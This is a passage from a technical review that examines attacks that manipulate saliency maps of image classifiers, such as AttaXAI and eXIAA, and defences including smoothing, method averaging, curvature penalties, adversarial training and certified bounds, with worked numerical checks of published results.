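Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the map error fell by about a third while the image error more than tripled. In many runs the map stopped improving after roughly 25,000 queries. After 30,000 queries, the average map error fell by only 12% while the image error grew by half, so an attacker would often do better to stop early.

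The image keeps changing because the score doesn't penalise the size of the perturbation. The white-box attack has no such penalty either, but its steps follow an exact derivative, whereas many of AttaXAI's steps are largely noise. Consistent with this, five times as many queries made the squared change only 3.3 times as large. Steady movement in one direction would have made it 25 times as large, so the result is closer to a random walk, though the shrinking learning rate probably accounts for some of the difference.

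### How close the maps came

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues don't state the scale of their maps, but the scores probably sum to one, as in the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues. AttaXAI uses the same weights for ImageNet as those experiments, $10^{11}$ and $10^6$, and its errors are about the size one would expect on that scale.

The spread of scores in the target map then matters most. The table shows what the final error would mean at three spreads, including those implied by Rieger and Hansen's tests for gradient maps (1.3) and guided backpropagation (2.3). The last column applies if the attacked map has the same spread as its target.

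| Standard deviation of target, relative to average score | Error of a completely flat map | Correlation implied by AttaXAI's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |
| 1.3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.41 |
| 2.3 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.81 |

The average could therefore mean anything from no match to a fairly good one. For targets like typical gradient maps, a flat map that highlights nothing would have had a lower error.

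Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also report that, for most configurations, the error on this network reached about $10^{-10}$ for every method except guided backpropagation, which was ten times as robust. For a gradient map, an error of $10^{-10}$ would imply a correlation of about 0.93, an excellent match. If four methods had an error of $10^{-10}$ and the fifth had $10^{-9}$, however, the average would be $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$, about a third of the figure in their table. Either large errors in a minority of runs raised the average, or $10^{-10}$ is only a rough order of magnitude.

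My best reading would be that AttaXAI often produces a recognisable copy of the target and sometimes fails.

 The published pictures support the first half of that, but only correlations for all 100 pairs, before and after the attack, could confirm it.

Raw errors also mislead when the models take images of different sizes. Inception-v3's final map error, $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$, was lower than VGG-16's. But if Inception-v3 used its standard input of 299 by 299 pixels, its error is 4.5 times the squared average score, compared with 2.0 times for VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, VGG-16's final error of $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ is only 0.86 times the squared average score. The match may well be closer there, because the attacker has 16 queries for each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, compared with one query for every three values on ImageNet.

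### How visible the changes are

The image error also depends on the pixel scale, which the paper doesn't give. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.033 corresponds to a typical change of 46 brightness levels out of 255, which would be easy to notice. Many pretrained ImageNet networks take standardised values, in which one unit is a little under a quarter of the brightness range. On that scale, the same error corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels.

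The second reading fits better with pictures that look virtually identical. Even so, 10 levels is more than the 8 by which Ghorbani and colleagues allowed any value to change, and noise of 10 levels would lower SSIM to about 0.35 in a perfectly smooth part of the image. After 10,000 queries, the typical change would have been about 6 levels.

The table lists a final image error of $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for Inception-v3. This is almost certainly a misprint for $3.3 \times 10^{-2}$, since the four earlier values match those of VGG-16 exactly.

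The output error of $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ is easier to accept. If it is a sum of squared changes in the probabilities, the total change is about 0.002, close to the white-box result. If it is an average of squared changes over 1,000 classes, the total change is about 0.07, which could be a noticeable shift in confidence.

### Which maps were easiest to copy

Gradient maps had the lowest error in every experiment, so Vitrack Tamam and colleagues call them the least robust. Guided backpropagation usually had the highest error, and they call it the most robust. On Inception-v3, however, guided backpropagation was one of the two easiest methods to attack, and LRP, gradient times input and DeepLIFT were harder.

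Part of this ranking may come from the use of squared error as the measure. Given the spreads in the table above, guided backpropagation maps would have about three times the squared error of gradient maps even if the correlations were equally good. That would explain only part of the tenfold difference on VGG-16. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also remark that a smaller distance isn't always more convincing, which is another reason not to rank the methods by distance alone.

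### The cost of 50,000 queries

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues consider 50,000 queries affordable. At one query per second, an attack on a single image would take about 14 hours, and at a tenth of a cent per query it would cost $50, which someone with a strong motive could pay. Hiding the attack would be harder, because the operator would receive tens of thousands of noisy copies of the same photograph. A limit on queries per customer would stop the attack or slow it considerably.

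Ordinary image handling could also interfere with AttaXAI, which treats pixel values and map scores as precise numbers. A website that accepts only 8-bit images would round away the finest changes, and one that returns a coloured heatmap laid over the photograph would give the attacker much less precise scores. Nobody appears to have tested the attack under these conditions.

An attacker can reduce the number of queries by searching over fewer numbers. Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, build the perturbation from semi-transparent coloured circles. If each circle has a position, a radius, a colour and a transparency, it takes seven numbers to describe, so 100 circles take 700, compared with 150,528 for the pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour image. Williams and colleagues argue that attacks on individual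 pixels also struggle with coarser explanations, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, and report that their circles outperform earlier attacks on medical and natural images.

### eXIAA, an attack in one step

Pesce and colleagues eliminate the search. Their three-phase attack, eXIAA, blends faint traces of a second photograph into the original.

1. **Choose the second photograph.** Submit the original image and note the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. From a collection of photographs of that class, take the one that the classifier is most confident about. For a dog that the classifier might have taken for a cat, this would be a very typical cat.
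2. **Find its important values.** Compute the map of the second photograph, $\bar{x}$, and select the fraction $k$ of its values with the highest positive scores.
3. **Blend them in.** At those positions only, replace the original value $x_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$, and leave the rest of the image alone.

For example, with $\alpha = 0.06$, a pixel with value 0.40 in the original and 0.90 in the second photograph becomes $0.94 \times 0.40 + 0.06 \times 0.90 = 0.43$, a change of about 8 brightness levels.

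The "one step" takes more than one query, because the attacker has to submit every candidate photograph to find the one with the highest confidence. With 50 candidates, that is about 50 queries, a thousandth of AttaXAI's budget. The attacker needs only one map, that of the second photograph.

Pesce and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and of $k$ from 1% to 80%, and compared the results with random noise. The table gives the change in the map for $\alpha = 0.06$, as a percentage of the original scores. Each cell lists the figure for eXIAA first, then the one for noise.

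| Network and map | Map change, k = 1% | Map change, k = 20% | Confidence change (points), k = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 34.0 / 30.3 | 68.9 / 58.3 | 3.29 / 1.30 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 17.8 / 21.8 | 66.9 / 58.1 | 3.18 / 1.30 |
| ViT-B/16, gradient | 37.2 / 16.6 | 84.7 / 49.2 | 2.10 / 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 45.4 / 21.6 | 129.3 / 68.7 | 3.27 / 0.68 |

On the vision transformer, eXIAA changed the maps far more than noise did. On ResNet-18 its advantage was small, and for DeepLIFT SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines, noise changed the map more whenever $k$ was 1% or 5%. Pesce and colleagues' statement that eXIAA significantly outperforms noise at equal $\alpha$ is therefore too broad. The comparison also somewhat favours eXIAA, because its images had lower SSIM similarity to the originals than the noisy images did.

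The choice of the second photograph seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, photographs from the runner-up class changed the maps at least as much as photographs from other classes, and those with the highest confidence worked better than those ranked 95th to 100th. Using a runner-up photograph also pushes the classifier towards that class, which probably explains why confidence changed two to five times as much as under noise. This could flip the label of an image if the two classes are nearly tied.

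eXIAA disrupts the original map but does not dictate a new one. Its stated goal is to make the new map as different as possible from the old one, and no target map appears anywhere in the method. The material it blends in comes from the bright parts of the second photograph's map, so the new map might come to resemble that one. If it did, an attacker could steer the map by choosing a photograph with its subject in the right place. Pesce and colleagues did not compare the two maps, and their rule for choosing the photograph ignores where its subject is.

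## Defences and how they hold up when the attacker knows them

A defence may stop attacks designed for an ordinary saliency map but fail against an attacker who knows about it and targets the defended map directly. Few published defences have been tested against such an attacker. Some defences change only how the user computes the map, while others retrain a network or come with a mathematical guarantee.

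### Why smoothing should help

An attacker who holds the output constant can turn the gradient only where the surface of equal output bends. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues derived a bound from this. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient map scaled to length one, and let $d(x, x')$ be the length of the shortest path along the surface between two images. For a softplus network,

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(x, x')$$

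Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature near the image, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The map can change by at most this curvature times the distance travelled. A lower $\beta$ smooths the kinks and so lowers the limit. ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the formula gives no limit.

This is a reason to expect smoothing to help, but it doesn't guarantee that it will for any particular image. Two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the bound rules something out only if $\beta C d$ is below 2. $C$ grows with the product of the weights' sizes across the layers, so in a deep network it is probably far too large to meet that condition. The path along a curved surface between two images that look the same can also be much longer than the straight line between them.

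### Two ways to smooth a map

In **β-smoothing**, the defender keeps the original ReLU network for the prediction but computes the map on a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, using a low $\beta$ to smooth out ReLU's kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. The attacker makes the same kind of copy but uses a $\beta$ of 10 to 100 to stay close to the original network.

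In the earlier two-pixel model, $g(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, changing the image from $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ to $(0.49,\ 0.50)$ flips the ordinary gradient map from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. With smoothing at $\beta = 10$, the same change moves the map only from about $(0.525,\ 0.475)$ to $(0.475,\ 0.525)$, and at $\beta = 1$ the scores move by only 0.005. Knowing about the smoothing doesn't help the attacker much here. At $\beta = 1$, even turning the first pixel black, which leaves the output at 0.50, only moves the map to $(0.38,\ 0.62)$.

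**SmoothGrad**, a method from 2017 for making maps less grainy, adds random noise to $N$ copies of the image and averages their maps:

$$h_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x + \epsilon_i)$$

If the noise on each pixel of $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ has a standard deviation of 0.12, the first pixel is brighter in about 52% of the copies. The average map over many copies is then about $(0.52,\ 0.48)$, and about $(0.48,\ 0.52)$ after the swap. With only 10 copies, chance typically shifts each score by about 0.16.

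Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is closely related to replacing ReLU with softplus. For a network with a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the average over infinitely many copies exactly equals the softplus gradient if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods' maps look similar.

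β-smoothing needs much less compute than SmoothGrad. It takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as an ordinary gradient map, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input and typically uses 10 to 50 copies. Applying SmoothGrad to integrated gradients with 30 points would take 300 to 1,500 gradient computations per map.

### Recovering the map, and attacking it again

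Dombrowski and colleagues first tried both defences on images that an attacker had optimised for the ordinary map. As they lowered $\beta$, the map's correlation with the attacker's target fell and its correlation with the original map rose. They plot this for the gradient and LRP and report the same result for all six methods. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad, with 10 copies per image, had the same effect. So smoothing can undo an existing attack, at least if the attacker didn't expect it.

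In the harder test, the attacker optimised the defended map directly. The researchers ran 100 targeted attacks on the ordinary maps, on maps smoothed with $\beta = 0.8$ and on SmoothGrad maps. For most images, the smoothed maps ended up further from the target than the ordinary maps by all three similarity measures, although the attacks on them changed the images at least as much. This held for β-smoothing with all six methods and for SmoothGrad with the two tested, the gradient and LRP.

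The comparison is not quite even for gradient maps, because the attack on the β-smoothed map ran for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00025, while the attack on the ordinary map ran for 1,500 steps at 0.001. A longer attack might have come closer to the target, though it would probably also have changed the image more visibly. The LRP results are more convincing because the attacks used the same number of steps and the same learning rate with and without smoothing. The SmoothGrad results also avoid this problem, since those attacks ran for 1,500 steps at a higher learning rate than the attacks on ordinary maps.

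Dombrowski and colleagues plot these results image by image and give no averages, so it is hard to tell how close the attacks came to the target. Smoothing also makes one part of the attack easier, because a softplus map has a useful derivative everywhere. The attacker can therefore optimise the victim's own map instead of a copy that might behave differently.

These attacks also changed the image only by adding a small amount to each pixel value. Other attacks make non-additive changes. One version of ADV², for example, shifts pixels slightly. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Vlachos (2022) found in *On Smoothed Explanations* that smoothed maps resist mainly additive attacks, and that a combination of additive and non-additive changes can still manipulate them. This is the clearest evidence that an attacker who knows about smoothing can get around it.

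### Which function a smoothed map explains

Rieger and Hansen object that β-smoothing uses one network to classify and another to explain, which they think defeats the purpose of an explanation. For example, in the two-pixel model at $(0.90,\ 0.10)$, the output depends only on the first pixel, so the correct gradient is $(1, 0)$. With $\beta = 1$, the map is $(0.69,\ 0.31)$, which gives almost a third of the importance to the second pixel, even though doubling its brightness would not change the prediction. The softplus copy also makes a different prediction, 1.27 instead of 0.90.

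SmoothGrad runs the deployed network on every noisy copy, but a similar objection applies. An average of gradients is the gradient of an averaged function, so the map describes the network's behaviour over a neighbourhood of the image. That can be an advantage. At $(0.50,\ 0.49)$, a tiny change could make either pixel decisive, and a map of about $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ shows this better than $(1, 0)$ does. How much smoothing is acceptable therefore depends on whether the user wants to know about this exact image or about images like it.

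*SAM* (2020), a study of how sensitive saliency maps are to a method's settings, offers some evidence for the objection. It compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet with plain gradient maps of another ResNet that was trained to be robust. As the number of noisy copies rose from 0 to 800, the ordinary network's maps grew more similar to the robust network's. A user might then believe that the two classifiers work in the same way. However, the cause could be harmless if both networks rely on the same objects and noise in the ordinary network's plain gradient hides this, because removing the noise would then reveal a real similarity.

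A more direct test is whether the map predicts how changing the pixels affects the output. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures the error of such predictions, which it calls infidelity. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, widening SmoothGrad's noise first reduced this error and then increased it, while the maps kept becoming more stable. Moderate smoothing can therefore make a map both more stable and more accurate, but further smoothing can make it less accurate even as it becomes more stable. Ajalloeian and colleagues also found settings where smoothed maps were better than plain gradients and settings where they were worse.

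*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) tested saliency maps on images from an attack that changes the label. It scored each map by deleting the highlighted pixels and by keeping only those pixels, then checking how the classifier responded. On an ordinary ResNet-50, at the smallest perturbation, SmoothGrad scored 0.18 out of 1 and the plain gradient 0.03. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the scores were 0.38 and 0.40. Smoothing therefore did not cause SmoothGrad's low score on the ordinary network, since the unsmoothed map did worse. The results for the trained network suggest that smoothing adds little once the network is robust.

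### Fitting a mask to noisy copies

Lim and colleagues propose an alternative called RelEx, which searches for a mask $m$ that works for many noisy copies $x_i$ of the image at once. Leaving out a term that penalises evidence outside the mask, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_c(m \odot x_i) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term rewards a mask that lets the classifier recognise class $c$ in every copy, and the second keeps the mask small.

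Lim and colleagues ran the targeted attack by Dombrowski and colleagues and the scrambling attack by Ghorbani and colleagues against RelEx itself, and neither succeeded on any image. The attacks may have failed only because they do not suit this kind of map. Like MASK, RelEx finds its map by a search, and ADV² could attack MASK only after Zhang and colleagues had added a way to follow how the search responds to the image. Lim and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too weak but did not investigate further. They then tested RelEx on images made to fool other methods, which is a much easier test to pass.

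On those images, the classifier almost always predicted the original class when the photograph was multiplied by its RelEx mask. The masks were no more stable than other maps, as measured by rank correlation with the mask of the unaltered image. The class test may also favour RelEx, because RelEx optimises its masks to produce a high score for the class. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 images from one class, RelEx found masks that scored close to 1 for each of the ten classes. Lim and colleagues count this as a strength, but a mask that can make a network predict any class may be acting as an attack on the classifier, a problem Fong and Vedaldi had noticed with their own masks.

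### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen average a network's LRP, guided backpropagation and gradient maps, after scaling each to sum to one, without changing the network. Attacks transfer poorly between methods, so an attacker has to find one perturbation that shifts all three maps toward the target. If only the guided backpropagation map matches the target, two-thirds of the average still comes from the other maps.

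A mathematical argument also supports averaging the scores of several saliency methods. Suppose a pixel's true importance is 0.5 and two methods score it 0.3 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10, while the squared error of their average score, 0.6, is only 0.01. The reduction of 0.09 equals the variance of the two scores. The argument assumes that a true importance exists, and it doesn't limit what an attacker can do. If a perturbation drives every method to the same wrong score, the variance is zero and averaging gains nothing.

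The test of averaging three saliency methods is one of the strictest for any of these defences. The attacker knew the network's weights, the three methods and their proportions, and optimised the average map directly towards the map of another photograph. Across 100 images, the map's correlation with the target rose by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. Top-10% overlap rose by 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.49. Averaging clearly helped, but the attacker still changed the map a great deal.

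The attack also changed the images less than attacks on any single method did, with a mean squared change of 0.0013 compared with 0.0027 for the gradient. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness. But the search ran for a fixed number of steps, so the less visible change could also mean that the attacker had room to go further.

The defence did much worse when the attacker only wanted to hide something. In another test, the attack tried to remove all importance from a central square covering a quarter of the image. The square's share of the average map fell from 0.37 to 0.051. It kept 14% of its original importance, compared with 1% to 6% for single methods, but a map that spread importance evenly would have given it a share of 0.25. An attacker who wants a specialist to overlook the centre of a scan would still largely succeed.

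Zhang and colleagues had also suggested showing users several kinds of map, but foresaw two difficulties. The maps may disagree even on an unaltered image, which makes them hard to combine, and an attacker can include every map in the loss. Rieger and Hansen's attack on the average tests the second difficulty, but only for three methods that all pass scores back through the network. A mixture that included MASK or a trained explainer might be harder to attack.

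### Training networks with less curvature

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties explanations should have, recommends making the network itself robust first, since explaining an overly sensitive network has little value. This also avoids the objection to β-smoothing, because the same network then makes the prediction and produces the map.

In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. Weight decay keeps the weights small during training, which lowers their bound on the curvature. Training with softplus from the start lowers it too. Their most direct method adds a penalty on curvature to the training loss:

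$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\zeta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $H(x)$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the output at training image $x$. The penalty sums the squares of its entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the table has about 9.4 million entries. To avoid computing them all, the researchers draw a random vector $v$ and use

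$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \big\| \nabla (v \cdot \nabla f) \big\|^2$$

This needs only two backward passes per random vector, and the average over many vectors is exactly right.

The next table gives the results for a small CIFAR-10 network with softplus ($\beta = 10$) and no weight decay. The correlation is between the gradient map of each test image and that of the same image with random noise added. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

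| Penalty $\zeta$ | Accuracy | Correlation under noise | Size of Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 | 504 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 85.65% | 0.60 | 57 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 85.74% | 0.73 | 21 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 85.56% | 0.84 | 8.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 84.12% | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 10⁻³ | 82.40% | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻² | 80.07% | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Up to a penalty of $10^{-5}$, the maps became far more stable with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy fell and the correlation soon stopped improving. The rising correlations show that the networks did not reduce the penalty only by shrinking their outputs, since that would shrink every gradient without changing how importance is distributed.

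Weight decay also helped on its own. In ReLU networks, a moderate amount raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.62 and left accuracy about the same. Doubling that amount lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points. A network that combined all three methods had more stable maps under every attribution method tested. For example, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP.

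Dombrowski and colleagues describe the noisy images as "adversarially perturbed", but they did not optimise the noise. They tested no attack that aims for a target map, scrambles the map or exploits the remaining curvature. Stability under noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack, since LRP was the most stable method under noise and was still easy to manipulate. The theory gives a better reason for optimism. If the Hessian's size is at most $H^*$ everywhere on the path to the attacked image, the gradient can change by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path, however the perturbation was chosen and even if the output changes slightly. But training reduces the Hessian only at the training images, and an attacker will look for nearby points where it is still large.

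In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) penalise only the largest curvature instead of the whole Hessian. They also observe that smoothness may affect how well an attack transfers between attribution methods. If smoother networks make transfer easier, retraining a network to be smoother could weaken the protection gained by averaging several maps.

### Training on attacked images

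Another approach is to include attacks in the training itself. Zhang and colleagues did this for RTS, the explainer network that predicts a map directly. In their method, adversarial interpretation distillation, training alternates between the explainer's usual loss and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aid}} = -\,\| e(x) - e(A(x)) \|_1$$

where $e(x)$ is the explainer's map and $A(x)$ is the image after an ADV² attack. The minus sign means that training pushes the two maps apart. This makes sense against ADV², because a map that changes visibly along with the prediction gives the attack away.

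The retrained explainer gave nearly the same maps as before on unaltered images, but its maps changed more when random noise caused the classifier to make mistakes. ADV² could no longer keep the maps of attacked images close to the originals. The target map in this test was the image's own benign map, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to impose a different map. This training might even help an attacker who keeps the prediction and changes only the map, because it rewards the explainer for reacting strongly to small perturbations.

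Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, train the classifier to keep its map steady instead. For each training image $x$, an ordinary attack finds a perturbed version $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong. The training loss then includes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \lambda\, \| h(x) - h(x') \|_2$$

where KL measures the difference between the class probabilities for the two images and $h$ is the Grad-CAM map. A further term pulls the map towards a guide that marks where importance should be. To avoid the cost of human annotations, the guide is simply a greyscale copy of the photograph. Chen and colleagues argue that this picks out objects and their outlines, but taken literally it also rewards a network for finding a white wall more important than a black dog.

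Chen and colleagues' method made predictions much more robust. Accuracy under attack rose from 38.51% with ordinary training to 98.23% on Caltech101 photographs, and from 4.24% to 55.66% on LabelMe. There is much less evidence about the maps. The paper shows heatmaps for three photographs before and after an attack on the prediction, and the heatmaps from Chen and colleagues' network stay on the dog while those from other networks move off it. They did not test attacks that aim for a target map, or any attack that changes the map and keeps the label.

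Robustness to label attacks may not carry over to those cases. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes a gradient map most is nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the score most. Training on perturbations that raise the classification error could therefore include few of the perturbations that change the map. The paper's theoretical results don't rule this out, because they assume that the map changes by at most a fixed multiple of the perturbation's size.

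### Guarantees that cover every attacker

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the map by more than a stated amount, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

Averaging over noise makes such proofs possible. In the two-pixel model, suppose the user adds noise to the difference in brightness, drawn uniformly from between −0.2 and 0.2. At $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ the difference is 0.01, so the first pixel is brighter in 52.5% of the noisy copies. Any attack that shifts the difference by 0.02 shifts the whole range of noisy differences by the same amount. That range is 0.4 wide, so the old and new ranges share 95% of their length, and the attack can change each score by at most 0.05.

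*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* applies uniform noise to image classifiers and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps. This guarantee is useful only if the minimum is high, because even a flat map can have a high cosine similarity to the original.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels and works with any attribution method, including one that the user can only query. It makes many noisy copies of the image, reduces the map for each copy to a set of important pixels, and counts how often each pixel is in the set. A pixel that is in the set, or outside it, for a clear majority of the copies keeps that status under every perturbation up to a certain length. This defends directly against region targets, because an attacker who stays within that length cannot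 remove a pixel certified as important or add one certified as unimportant.

The permitted length is the main weakness. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual formula for certificates of this kind is

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is already heavy, and 90% of the votes, the radius is about 0.32. An attacker could spend all of that on a single pixel value and change it by 82 brightness levels. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, it allows a change of only about a fifth of a level each.

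The attacks on maps spread their changes across many pixels. Altering every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 12. Certifying against a perturbation that long with the same share of votes would take noise with a standard deviation of about 9.5, many times the brightness range. Real maps may withstand much more than the certificate guarantees, because the formula has to hold even for the worst possible network. Certificates based on length also work poorly against attacks that shift pixels, since moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change many values by a large amount while the photograph looks the same.
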